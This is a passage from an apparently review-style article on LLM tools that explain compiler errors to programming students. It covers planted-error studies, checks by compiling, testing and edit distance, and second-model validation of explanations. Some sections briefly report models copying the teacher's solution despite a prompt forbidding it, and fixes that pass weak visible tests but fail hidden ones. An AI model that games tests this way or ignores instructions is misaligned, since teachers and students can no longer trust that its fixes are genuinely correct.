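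Zhou and colleagues suggest that their students may have been too inexperienced to learn from the hints, and that they received few hints because compile-time errors were rare. The design also limits what the experiment can show about lasting effects, because hints returned at the start of every module. Students never had to work without them for long, and those who knew the hints would return had less reason to remember an explanation.

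A stricter test would compare students on work they do weeks later without help, such as an exam or a final project. *It's Complicated* (2026) relates the feedback students received earlier to their performance on final-project exercises for which they received no direct feedback. Later performance is closer to what a course is meant to achieve than the number of attempts at the current error. But students who receive the most feedback may be the ones who make the most mistakes, so unless feedback is assigned at random, a useful tool could appear to harm the students it helps.

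Projects and exams also combine many skills, so they could fail to show a narrow improvement in handling error messages. Researchers could add a short debugging task in which every student repairs the same unfamiliar program using only the compiler's message. If students who had used a model's explanations fixed the program faster or more often than the others, they would have learned something about reading error messages that they could apply without the explanations.

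## Whether students notice wrong advice

In Wang and colleagues' large trial, students saw GPT's messages before anyone could check them and still did better on average, though some may have followed wrong messages. Checking a model's output before releasing it is of little use if beginners recognise wrong advice and ignore it, so whether a course should do this depends largely on how students respond to wrong advice.

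The argument for checking has four premises:

- Some of the output is wrong.
- Wrong output reads like correct output.
- Beginners know too little to tell the two apart.
- Acting on wrong output costs students time or teaches them a false rule.

Plenty of evidence shows that some output is wrong. In the courses that used *dcc --help*, an estimated 13% of answers contained incorrect guidance. The error rate depends heavily on the task and the model. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which human tutors checked 3,617 maths messages that a model had drafted for British pupils and found factual errors in only 5.

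Errors may also mostly affect the students who need help. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports errors in 7% of 2,389 pieces of model-written feedback on statistics exams. The rate was 11% for feedback on wrong answers and 3% for feedback on correct ones.

The evidence that wrong output reads like correct output is mostly researchers' impressions, such as that Codex sounds confident when it is wrong. Experiments support the other two premises, but they used answers to statistics questions or whole programs. No one appears to have published an experiment that gave students false explanations of error messages to see whether they believed them.

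### A chatbot with planted errors

The most direct test of whether learners notice errors comes from statistics teaching. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for an introductory course and programmed it to make specific factual errors. While working on practice problems, learners could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

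The 177 participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university. Those who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for participants whose chatbot made no errors.

Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the 15% figure could be too low. But if most had rejected the wrong answers, their accuracy would probably not have fallen by half. The study was quasi-experimental, so pre-existing differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in accuracy, but the gap seems too large for them to explain most of it.

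Accuracy fell more among women and among participants who knew less about statistics beforehand. Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Li explained that some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This habit works worst for people who know little, because they most need to check but will rarely see a conflict.

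Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who used a chatbot to search for information. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to find the right one.

Li suggests that teachers could withhold chatbots until students have learned the basics. This would be hard to do for error messages, which beginners see as soon as they start to program.

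A student with a broken program does have one advantage over these learners, because running the program can show that a fix doesn't work.

### Reading code that a model wrote

Students can reject a bad fix before trying it only if they can read code well enough to see what it does. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested this with 32 students who had completed one programming course. For each of five problems, students read a description of a Python function and worked out what it should return for three inputs. They then read a function written by Meta's Code Llama model and predicted what it would actually return. Half of the functions were faulty, and the researchers reminded students that the code might have bugs.

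One function was supposed to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "stop" and "dog", it should return "god" and "pots". The faulty version reverses each word again after sorting and returns "dog" and "stop".

Students predicted all three results correctly in 32.5% of attempts, and did significantly worse when the function was faulty. Of the 32 students, 29 predicted the result that the description called for at least once when the code produced a different one. Only three said they had assumed the code would work. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to trust what a machine produces.

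Some of these answers may have been guesses. More than half of the students came across Python features they didn't know, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. A student who can't follow the code might repeat the answer from the description as a best guess. That guess is right whenever the function is correct, so students would seem better at reading correct code than they are. Whether they trusted the code or guessed, these students would not have caught the mistake by reading it.

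### Beginners led astray

In *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather, Reeves and colleagues observed how wrong suggestions affect beginners while they write a program. They tracked the eye movements of 21 students in a first C++ course and asked them to think aloud. The program had to read a series of numbers and report whether more were positive or negative. Students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types.

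The researchers concluded that the tools had misled two students. For one of them, Copilot suggested `total+=num;`, which adds up the numbers instead of counting them. The student accepted this, built more code around it, and discovered the mistake only after rereading the assignment. The counts were still wrong because the variables had no starting values, but ChatGPT, like Copilot, recommended adding up the numbers. It identified the real problem only after the student pasted in the code again and insisted that the program still didn't work.

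For the other student, Copilot suggested five separate variables for the input. The student kept four, guessed that the program would always receive four numbers, and wrote almost the same code for each. The program passed 1 of 25 tests.

These two students took 21 and 25 minutes to finish. The 11 students who showed none of the difficulties the researchers looked for took 12 minutes on average. The bad suggestions can't explain the whole difference, because students with lower grades were generally slower.

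Stronger students also received poor suggestions, but ignored them. One accepted only 2 of Copilot's 20 suggestions and finished in under seven minutes. Prather and colleagues consider recognising suggestions that won't work an important skill for beginners. The study had only 21 students, so it illustrates how weaker students can suffer more from poor suggestions but can't measure how much more.

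The tools also helped students finish the problem. All but one finished within 35 minutes, while 11 of 31 students in an earlier study had failed to finish the same problem in that time without AI. The researchers doubt that finishing the problem meant students understood it, because most of the ten who struggled seemed to think they understood more than they did.

Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, designed a Java exercise to be difficult for a chatbot. They gave 37 students at the University of Hamburg the exercise and a chatbot that used GPT-3.5. In the first part, students had to write code that made a given class crash with a particular run-time error. Only 7 of the chatbot's 80 solutions to this part were correct, although most of its solutions to the second part and most of its answers to general questions were right. The exercise page ran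 each submission and showed whether it had failed.

Of the 37 students, 23 used the chatbot, and 17 of those asked it for a complete solution. The researchers examined submissions that students made after consulting it. In 54.3% of them, the code was the chatbot's with no meaningful change, while 2.5% drew on a written explanation. When a submission failed, students often returned to the chatbot for another solution, which usually failed too. Two students each asked for a corrected version 13 times. In the whole experiment, students asked only twice for an explanation of an answer that had turned out to be wrong.

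### Can students find out for themselves?

One objection to checking fixes is that students can try them and see whether they work. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In a first-year C course at the University of Auckland, 917 students described programs in words, and GPT-4o mini wrote the code. If the code was correct, the system usually replaced it with a version with a small planted bug, such as a counter that went up by 2 instead of 1. Students saw which tests the program failed, but not whether the bug was planted or the model's own.

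Many students responded to the first faulty program by editing it themselves. Among these students, 92% of those with a planted bug repaired it without asking the model again, compared with 63% of those with a bug the model had made itself. The typical repair of a planted bug changed four characters. The system planted bugs only in otherwise correct programs, so students with planted bugs had less to repair.

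Beginners can therefore often repair code that is nearly right, once they know it is wrong. The failed tests had already shown them that, so the experiment did not measure whether students would have noticed the bugs themselves. A failed test does not show what to do next, though, and many of Rahe and Maalej's students kept submitting wrong code after seeing their programs fail.

A false explanation beside a working fix is harder to detect. Suppose a student writes this line:

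```
print("Total: " + 5)
```

If a student uses `+` inside `print` to join text to the number 5, Python reports a run-time error because `+` can't join text to a number. A model might propose `str(5)` to turn the number into text, and explain that `print` can display only text. The fix works, but the explanation is false, since `print(5)` is valid. The student could go on converting every number before printing it and never see an error. The false rule won't help when the same error appears on a line without `print`.

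How often a false explanation causes this harm depends partly on whether students read it. The second student that Copilot misled later asked ChatGPT for help, and the eye tracker showed that they skipped its explanation and went straight to the code. Students who copy a fix without reading the explanation learn nothing from it, whether it is true or false. Explanations matter more when a tool withholds code, because students have nothing else to act on.

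### Do the alternatives mislead students too?

Standard error messages can also send students to the wrong place, and no teacher checks them for each program. Prather and colleagues observed one student who had left out a closing brace and added it at the line the compiler reported, which was the wrong place. The program compiled but failed every test. Another student had accidentally deleted the `if` from an `else if`, and the compiler reported a missing semicolon.

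Both students turned to ChatGPT. When the second pasted in only the error message, ChatGPT also recommended a semicolon. Once it had the code, it identified the real mistake in both programs. Withholding a model's answer therefore leaves the student with an error message that may be misleading too. This is a good reason to judge a check by the correct answers it blocks as well as the wrong ones, but it doesn't justify showing students an answer that a simple test could have shown to be wrong.

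Another objection is that students can use a general chatbot anyway, as *dcc --help* points out. Teaching assistants quoted in *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) reported that students frequently paste their advice into ChatGPT. If a course's tool often refuses to answer, some students will probably go to a chatbot without such checks, and they may forget to include their code. But this is mainly an argument for offering a tool that answers most requests, and a course can still remove the wrong answers it can detect.

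### Can mistakes teach scepticism?

The developers of *dcc --help* also see wrong explanations as a chance to discuss the limits of AI with students and encourage a "scepticism-first approach". In written reflections, many students in the Auckland course said that the planted bugs had given them practice in debugging and understanding code, and some described working more cautiously with AI. The course had no comparison group without planted bugs, so Pădurean and colleagues could not show that students became better at noticing errors elsewhere.

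*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites a study of academic writing in which students, who didn't know who had written each comment, rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and fewer than 20% of their instructors'. But beginners who don't understand an error message have much less to judge advice against than essay writers, who know what they meant to write. A high rejection rate also doesn't show that students rejected the right comments.

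A mistake can teach scepticism only if the student finds out about it. In the Auckland exercise, the tests exposed every planted bug. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants failed to report most of the errors, and those errors reduced their accuracy. Leaving unknown mistakes in a help tool is therefore a poor substitute for an exercise in which students look for planted bugs.

The review *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends that students repeatedly practise with correct output, subtly wrong output and output that is "correct for the wrong reason". It says they also need independent ways to judge the output, such as tests and documentation. A course could include this practice in a planned exercise and still check the help that students receive when they are stuck.

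### Warning labels

Before each explanation, *dcc --help* prints the warning "Here is an AI generated explanation. Be careful - it may be wrong!" Its developers did not test whether this warning changed what students did.

The warning is the same every time, so it can't help students tell wrong answers from right ones. At the estimated error rate of 13%, about seven out of eight warnings would appear above correct guidance, and students may learn to ignore them. The tool could make the warning more informative without checking any answers by basing it on the type of error, which is already available. Run-time errors would justify a stronger warning because the tool's guidance on them was wrong far more often.

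In the closest test of such a label, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, studied a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every response. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that the expressions of uncertainty needed to be more credible, and that learners who stopped using the chatbot needed help to stay engaged with the work.

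They also found that shorter answers helped learners detect errors in reasoning but did not lead them to consult other sources more. Short explanations of error messages may therefore make some mistakes easier to notice, though nobody has tested this.

Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough for students to notice wrong advice. Students in Zi and colleagues' study had a reminder that the code might be faulty, and the lecturer in Prather and colleagues' study had often discussed misleading AI answers in class. Software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) knew that AI might give them wrong information but accepted the risk. One of them, short of time, began checking an answer by asking a different AI model.

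Labeling the source as AI may not help much, either. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computing students' reactions to a tutor they believed was human and one they believed was AI. The students usually explained away or played down a tutor's mistakes, with no consistent difference between the two. The evidence is weak because students reported only a handful of mistakes for each tutor.

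### Limits on use

When a student requests many explanations in a short time, *dcc --help* displays a warning to use it sparingly and to understand the code they are writing. The developers describe this as rate-limiting. The tool is also unavailable in exams.

A limit on use might interrupt the cycle that Rahe and Maalej observed, in which students kept asking for another fix. A pause after the third failed attempt, for example, could prompt a student to reread the code or ask a teacher. But a limit on the number of requests could also stop a student who is using the tool sensibly on several unrelated errors, so a limit on repeated failures with the same error would probably work better. Neither kind of limit makes the answers more accurate, and the first answer can still mislead a student.

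The developers briefly compared final exam results with those of previous terms and found no significant drop. This is some evidence that students had not become badly dependent on the tool. But the comparison involved different students, and it can't separate the effect of the limits from that of the explanations.

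## Checking a fix by compiling and running it

Beginners often don't notice when advice is wrong, so a help tool could check each fix before a student sees it. Tools that repair students' programs typically check whether the fixed program compiles or parses, then whether it passes the assignment's tests, and finally how close it is to what the student wrote.

### Four fixes for a missing colon

Suppose an exercise asks for a function that averages a list of numbers, and a student submits this:

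```
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The `for` line needs a colon at the end. Since version 3.10, Python reports "expected ':'", while older versions report only "invalid syntax". A model might propose any of these fixes:

- Indent both lines of the loop by four more spaces.
- Delete both lines of the loop.
- Replace the whole body of the function with `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`.
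- Add the colon.

The first check is to parse the fixed program or, in a language such as Java, to compile it. The indented version fails this check because the colon is still missing. The check is fast and doesn't run the program. In Python it shows only that the code follows the grammar, but Java and OCaml compilers also reject undefined names and conflicting types.

The version without the loop parses, but its `total` stays at 0, so the function returns 0 for any non-empty list of numbers. Tests can catch this by calling the function with chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. If the assignment's two tests check that `average([2, 4, 9])` returns 5 and `average([-3, 3])` returns 0, the function without the loop fails the first, because it returns 0 both times. A program that passes both tests could still return wrong answers for other lists.

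The one-line formula passes both tests, and an experienced programmer might well prefer it. But it discards a loop that was correct except for one character, and the student would not learn what was wrong with the loop. The third check therefore measures edit distance, here the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace.

| Proposed fix | Parses | Passes the tests | Edit distance |
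|---|---|---|---|
| Indent the loop | No | | 8 |
| Delete the loop | Yes | No | 47 |
| Use the one-line formula | Yes | Yes | At least 54 |
| Add the colon | Yes | Yes | 1 |

No set edit distance makes a fix acceptable, so a tool has to choose a limit or pick the closest of several candidates. PyFiXV, a tool for Python syntax errors, selects its fix by edit distance. Without the other checks, though, edit distance is a poor guide. Indenting the loop looks like a modest change, and replacing the `+` with a `-` would have a distance of 1, the same as adding the colon.

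### The same fix with a false explanation

Suppose the model adds the colon but its explanation is "Your indentation is wrong", the false diagnosis that Codex often gave. The program still passes all three checks because the fix is the same and none of the checks uses the explanation.

A fix that passes every test can come with a wrong explanation. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learner-Tailored Program Repair*, tested models on 407 learners' programs that they had selected because GPT-4o could rarely repair them. Their system showed GPT-4o similar mistakes that other people had made on the same exercise, along with the corrections, and let it retry up to three times. 91% of its fixes passed all the tests, but only 34% of the accompanying bug descriptions matched a bug on a list that experienced programmers had checked, and the descriptions covered only 52% of the bugs on that list.

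Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether the descriptions matched. It agreed with human evaluators on 93% of individual comparisons but on only 68% of programs as a whole, so the figures for descriptions are approximate. The programs also averaged more than two bugs each, which makes them harder to explain than a program that is only missing a colon. Still, the gap is too large for a tool to rely on a working fix as proof that the explanation is right.

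*Using Program Repair as a Proxy for Language Models' Feedback Ability* (Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas, 2024) found that models that are better at repairing students' programs also tend to explain the problems more accurately and completely. This could help a teacher choose a model, but it can't show whether a particular explanation is true.

### How many repairs pass each check

Pitts, Pandya and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant recent results for compile-time errors in *Automated Program Repair of Uncompilable Student Code*. They asked three models to correct only the syntax, with as few changes as possible, in 100 Java programs that failed to compile, from an introductory course in the United States. Each model repaired every program twice, once with just the code and once also with the compiler's message, the exercise and some worked examples.

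Four experts then judged whether each repair kept the program's control flow, meaning the order in which its parts run and the conditions under which they do. They also judged whether the repair made only syntactic changes, such as adding a bracket or correcting a variable's name.

| Model | Compiles | Keeps the control flow | Only syntactic changes | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
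| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 96.4% | 86.5% | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 97.9% | 83.9% | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96.0% | 88.5% | 67.8% | 24.4 |

These models scored about the same on the compile check but differed in the experts' judgements. The experts' percentages leave out some repairs, mainly ones that had failed an earlier check. Counting all 200 repairs from each model, 83% of GPT-5's, 78% of Gemini's and 58% of Claude's made only syntactic changes. A tool that checked only whether the program compiled would therefore have accepted many repairs that changed the student's logic, which the prompt prohibited. The extra context in the second prompt made no significant difference to any measure.

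Pitts and colleagues did not run tests, because they wanted to preserve the students' logic errors for research on how students learn. The clearest example of all three checks together is an older system, MMAPR, which Zhang, Cambronero and colleagues built with Codex and describe in *Repairing Bugs in Python Assignments Using Large Language Models* (2022). They tested it on 286 programs from an introductory course in India. Every program had at least one syntax error, and most also had logic errors.

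MMAPR first extracts the part of the program around the syntax error, so that Codex has less code to change unnecessarily. It prompts Codex for repairs with and without Python's error message and keeps those that parse. It then adds the assignment and its tests to the prompt, collects up to ten new candidates from each prompt, and removes any that crash or fail a test. If several remain, it returns the one with the smallest edit distance from the original program, counted in tokens.

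MMAPR produced a version that parsed for all 286 programs and one that passed every test for 86.7% of them. The share passing every test rose to 96.5% when the prompts included worked examples from other students whose programs had failed the same tests. Isolating the faulty part of the program reduced the average edit distance of the syntax repairs from 9.4 to 5.5 tokens.

In Leinonen and colleagues' study, the fixes the same model offered were correct 47% of the time. The programs differed, but the checks probably explain much of the gap, because MMAPR could generate many candidates and discard the bad ones. It used a temperature of 0.8, close to the setting that made Codex's single answers worse, but variety is useful when a tool can test the results. The 286 programs may also have been easier than average to repair, since they all came from students who eventually solved the exercise.

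The researchers compared MMAPR with a combination of two earlier tools, which repaired 67.1% of the programs. In one of these programs, a student had typed `=` instead of `+` inside a `print` call, in the last line of a `for` loop. The first tool removed the syntax error by deleting the whole loop, as in the example above. The second tool then got the program to pass the tests by effectively replacing the student's program with the teacher's solution.

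Fix rates depend heavily on which programs the researchers chose. In *Investigating the Proficiency of Large Language Models in Formative Feedback Generation*, a study of Java assignments, ChatGPT fixed 94% of the programs. GPT-4o fixed 18% of the difficult programs that Dai and colleagues selected when it had no examples and only one attempt.

### Staying close can cost correctness

A model may find it easier to write a new program than to repair someone else's. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, tested this with faulty solutions to programming contest problems, each paired with the author's own later correction. They measured the similarity of two programs by lines:

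similarity = lines kept / (lines kept + lines deleted + lines added)

Adding the colon to the averaging function keeps four lines and replaces one. The replacement counts as one deletion and one addition, so the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The one-line formula keeps only the `def` line, deletes four lines and adds one, so its similarity is 1/6, or 0.17.

The researchers then divided the similarity between the model's fix and the faulty program by the similarity between the author's fix and the faulty program, so a ratio of 1 means both fixes are equally close to the faulty program. The table combines the paper's results for GPT-5.1 on 356 faulty programs.

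| Instructions to GPT-5.1 | Closeness relative to the author's fix | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem without seeing the faulty program | 0.12 | 96% |
| Fix the program with as few changes as possible | 0.90 | 89% |
| Fix it under a longer, stricter set of rules | 0.98 | 84% |

Fewer programs passed as the requirement to make small changes became stricter. A tool that chose fixes only by running tests would therefore favour the approach that discards the student's work. Competitive programmers wrote these programs, and their mistakes were mostly harder to fix than a beginner's missing colon, so requiring small changes may reduce correctness less in an introductory course. Stoica and colleagues suggest enforcing minimal changes only when the program needs a small fix, but a tool would have to estimate the size of the fix in advance.

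How a tool measures closeness also affects which fix it selects. The line-based formula counts adding a colon the same as rewriting the whole line. *Benchmarking Educational Program Repair* (2024) cites research in which ROUGE, a score for how much text two documents share, was a better indicator of a good repair than edit distance.

### Letting the model compile and try again

When a fix fails a check, the tool can return the result to the model and ask for another attempt. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (January 2026) measured the effect of doing this with a compiler. Sixteen models wrote C programs for 699 tasks. Whenever a program failed to compile, the model received its code and the GCC compiler's message and tried again, up to five attempts in all. The models were correcting their own programs, so they had no student's work to preserve.

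The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. For all but the two smallest models, at least 92% of the programs that ever compiled had done so by the third attempt.

Correctness improved much less clearly. The researchers examined the programs for three of the tasks by hand, 48 produced without the compiler and 48 with it. With the compiler, the number that failed to compile, crashed or did not attempt the task fell from 26 to 14, but the number that fully solved the task rose only from 12 to 16. Many of the others ran but lacked something essential.

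Compiler messages could mislead the models, much as they mislead students. Using these messages, the models reduced syntax errors by about 75% and undefined references, usually a missing `main` function, by 87%. When a model had written in the wrong language, often Python, the message was less useful because it described the code as faulty C, and these errors fell by only 44%.

For students' programs, the retries usually rely on tests. *Counterexample Guided Program Repair Using Zero-Shot Learning and MaxSAT-based Fault Localization* (Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho, 2025) studies 1,431 C programs from an introductory course, all of which compiled but failed at least one test. A separate logic-based program finds the smallest set of lines that could account for the failures and replaces them with gaps for the language model to fill. If the completed program fails a test, the model receives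 that test and tries again.

One student's program was supposed to print the largest of three numbers but had two wrong conditions. Two of the six models could not repair it within 90 seconds, even with repeated tests and retries. When the two conditions were replaced with gaps for the models to fill, both succeeded on the first attempt. Across the whole collection of programs, this method helped all six models repair more programs and make smaller changes. However, it only works on programs that compile, so a tool would first have to fix errors such as a missing colon.

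The two models also copied the teacher's solution when the prompt included it, even though the prompt prohibited this. A copied solution passes every test, so only the check for closeness could detect it.

### Weak tests

Retries increase the risk that a fix passes the tests without being correct. If the averaging exercise had only the test with `[-3, 3]`, the function without the loop would pass, and a model that kept retrying might stop at that version.

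In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues (2025) measured how often fixes to professional Python projects passed a visible test written by a model but failed the developers' own hidden tests. Of the 229 fixes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the visible test, 50 (22%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the rate was 33%. The researchers then let the models revise the fixes that had failed the visible test. Claude produced 22 more fixes that passed it, but about two-thirds of those failed the hidden tests. The overall failure rates rose to 26% for Claude and 36% for GPT-4o.

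Better tests reduced the problem. When the visible tests were the ones the developers had written for the bug, only 6% of Claude's fixes and 11% of GPT-4o's failed the remaining tests, which were hidden. The hidden tests covered behaviour that had worked before the fix, so they were probably easier to pass. A teacher's tests for a short exercise might be more like the developers' tests, but they need to include inputs that expose likely mistakes.

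People also write fixes that fit only the tests. A decade earlier, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues studied older repair tools on small C programs written by students. They found that the tools were no worse than novice programmers in this respect.

A course can strengthen its tests by generating many random inputs and checking that the fixed program gives the same answers as the teacher's solution. Few random lists have an average of exactly 0, so these tests would quickly expose the missing loop. In their study of OCaml, Zhang and colleagues mention a Haskell system that combined GPT-4 with QuickCheck, a generator of such tests, and repaired 88.5% of programs.

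### Correct fixes that fail the checks

Tests can also block good help. A student who asks about the missing colon may not have written the `return` line yet. Adding the colon is still the right fix, but the function will return nothing and fail both tests. If the tool only accepts programs that pass the tests, the model has to finish the exercise for the student.

One alternative is to accept a fix that passes more tests than the student's version did. *Direct Repair Optimization* (Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas, 2025) used a similar rule to train small models. A repair earned 1 point for passing every test, half a point for passing more than before, and lost a point if it didn't compile. It could earn extra for closeness only if it passed every test. However, partial credit would be an unreliable check on unfinished programs. Deleting the loop from the averaging function earns half a point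 because the result passes the test with `[-3, 3]`, while adding the colon to the version without a `return` line earns nothing. It may be better to require only that unfinished programs parse after the fix and that the change is small.

Programs with several errors cause a similar difficulty. If the `return` line also lacked its last bracket, the program with the added colon would still fail to parse, and a strict check would reject a correct fix. A tool could accept a fix when the reported error disappears and another appears further down, but a bad fix can produce the same result by introducing a new error. Zhang and colleagues avoided the issue by testing only programs with one error, since the OCaml compiler reports only the first.

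Repairing the whole program before checking it is safer. One student's program in the MMAPR study was meant to test whether a word reads the same backwards. It lacked four colons, called a function that did not exist, used the wrong kind of division and printed unwanted text. MMAPR fixed all of these errors and kept the program's overall structure. Its repair had an edit distance of 52 tokens from the student's program, compared with 97 for the teacher's solution. A tool could check a full repair and then show the student only the change that fixes the first error.

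Sometimes the code is correct and the fault is in the student's set-up, such as a missing data file or an uninstalled library. If the tool's server has the file, the student's original program runs there without an error, so any harmless change would pass as a fix. If the server lacks the file, every fix fails. Zhang, Cambronero and colleagues had to leave out some assignments because their data didn't include the files that the programs read. A tool can detect many of these cases by running the original program first. If it doesn't get the error that the student reported, it should suggest checking the set-up instead of changing the code.

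### Running code safely

Tests run code that neither the teacher nor the tool's developer has read. The code may loop forever, use up the memory or delete files, even if nobody intended harm. The checker therefore has to run each program in isolation, with limits on time and memory and without access to other students' work. Stoica and colleagues ran their experiments in Docker, which keeps programs in separate containers, and Dai and colleagues used go-judge, a tool for running submitted programs in a restricted environment. Courses that grade programs automatically already need a similar setup and could also use it to check fixes.

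A course without such a system can still parse the fix and measure its edit distance, because neither check runs the program. For the averaging function, parsing would rule out the indented version, and edit distance would favour the colon over the other two. These checks would not catch a small change that broke the program, such as replacing the `+` with a `-`.

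## Checking an explanation with a second model or a teacher

A fix can compile and pass its tests even if the explanation beside it is false. A teacher could check the explanation, but students who used *dcc --help* asked for 64,119 explanations in ten weeks. Researchers have tried using a second language model as a validator that decides whether students see an explanation. The second model can follow the explanation to test whether it leads to the right program, or it can read the explanation and assess it.

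### Following an explanation to see where it leads

Phung, Cambronero and colleagues (2023), in *Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models*, built PyFiXV, a tool for Python syntax errors. It uses two forms of Codex, one that edits a program according to an instruction and one that continues a text. The tool works in three stages:

1. The editing model produces ten repaired versions of the student's program. PyFiXV discards those that don't parse and keeps the one with the smallest edit distance, counted in tokens. If none of them parses, the student gets no feedback.
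2. The other model receives the student's program, the lines that the fix changed and three worked examples, and writes an explanation. The examples come from a bank that experts wrote, and PyFiXV prefers ones with the same type of error.
3. The editing model now plays the student. It receives the faulty program and the explanation, but not the fix, and tries ten times to repair the program. PyFiXV counts how many of these programs match the fix from stage 1, ignoring spacing and comments. It shows the feedback only if the count reaches a set threshold.

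For the averaging function with the missing colon, the explanation "Line 3 needs a colon at the end" should lead the model to the same fix nearly every time. The false explanation "Your indentation is wrong" should lead it to change the indentation in at least some tries, and those programs would not match.

PyFiXV caught a mistake of this kind when a student's `print` line had a stray comma. Codex removed the comma but attributed the error to missing quotation marks around some text. The fix parsed, so checking only the fix would not have caught the wrong explanation. The simulated student did not arrive at the fix often enough when given the explanation, so PyFiXV withheld both.

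### Choosing the threshold

Precision is the share of feedback shown to students that is good, and coverage is the share of faulty programs for which students see feedback. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and reduces coverage.

Suppose the simulated student reproduces the fix in 80% of its tries after a good explanation and in 30% after a bad one. If an explanation passes when at least 3 of ten tries match the fix, almost all good explanations pass, but so do 62% of bad ones. Requiring 5 matches lets through 99% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones. Requiring 8 lets through fewer than 1% of the bad ones but also rejects a third of the good ones.

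Real explanations don't divide so neatly, so someone has to set the threshold using rated examples. Phung and colleagues split each collection of 240 programs into 120 for worked examples, 60 for choosing the threshold and 60 for testing. They chose the setting with the highest coverage among those with at least 70% precision, then repeated the process until every program had been in the test group once.

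They counted feedback as good only if it met all four parts of a strict standard:

- The fixed program parses and differs from the student's by only a few edits.
- The explanation covers every error and the change that each one needs.
- Its account of the errors and changes is correct.
- It is easy to understand and contains nothing redundant.

An explanation can be accurate and still fail, for example if it describes one missing bracket but omits another. Two experts rated 100 pieces of feedback with an agreement of 0.72 (kappa), and one of them then rated the rest without knowing which method had produced each piece.

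### What the check removed

One collection contained Python 3 programs from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The other came from TigerJython, a teaching environment that used Python 2.

| | Codeforces: precision | Codeforces: coverage | TigerJython: precision | TigerJython: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's own message beside the fix | 35.0% | 98.8% | 5.0% | 92.5% |
| Explanation written without seeing the fix | 15.6% | 98.8% | 15.8% | 92.5% |
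| Explanation written from the fix, no check | 55.2% | 98.8% | 38.9% | 92.5% |
| Explanation written from the fix, with the check | 72.4% | 64.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% |

For the 240 Codeforces programs, PyFiXV without the check would show feedback on about 237, and about 106 of the explanations would be bad. With the check, it would show feedback on about 154, and about 43 would be bad. The check therefore removes about 63 bad explanations, but also about 19 good ones. For the 240 TigerJython programs, the check reduces the bad explanations from about 136 to 18, but it also removes about 29 good ones, and 165 students would see no feedback.

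Much of the loss of coverage on TigerJython was unavoidable. The researchers calculated that, at the same precision, even a tool with access to the expert's ratings could have shown at most 47.1% of the feedback for TigerJython and 75.0% for Codeforces, because too many explanations were bad.

Improving the explanations before the check also made a large difference. Codex wrote far better explanations when it could see the fix, probably because it only had to describe a known change and didn't have to find the error. Without worked examples, precision was 3.0% on Codeforces and 0.9% on TigerJython. Many of those explanations may have failed on completeness or style, since Leinonen and colleagues, using a looser standard, judged that 48% of Codex's outputs contained a correct explanation.

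### A weaker model makes a better student

An explanation can pass PyFiXV's check just because the error is obvious. If the simulated student would add the missing colon without the explanation, ten matches don't show that the explanation was useful.

Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, checked explanations by comparing a second model's repairs with and without them. Their tool covers all kinds of errors, so it needs tests as well as a parser. GPT-4 receives the exercise, the student's program, a failed test and a fixed version of the program, and writes a detailed explanation and a one-sentence hint. GPT-3.5 then tries to repair the student's program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it.

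If *n₁* is the number of successful repairs without the explanation and *n₂* the number with it, the tool accepts the hint only when

*n₂* ≥ *n₁*, and either *n₂* ≥ 5 or *n₂* ≥ *n₁* + 2.5.

If a hint fails, the tool starts again, making at most three attempts. In one case, a program merged two words letter by letter but put the letters in the wrong order, and GPT-4's explanation described a different problem. GPT-3.5 repaired the program eight times out of ten without the explanation and never with it. The next two explanations also failed, so the student would have received no hint.

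The researchers tested the tool on 79 programs. Two human tutors also wrote hints, and each rated the models' hints and the other tutor's. A good hint had to be correct, informative and easy to understand, without giving away too much of the solution.

| Share of hints that were good | Basic algorithms (25 programs) | Text patterns (24) | Data analysis (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the exercise and program | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
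| GPT-4 with a failed test and a fix as well | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| The same, with the GPT-3.5 check | 94.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

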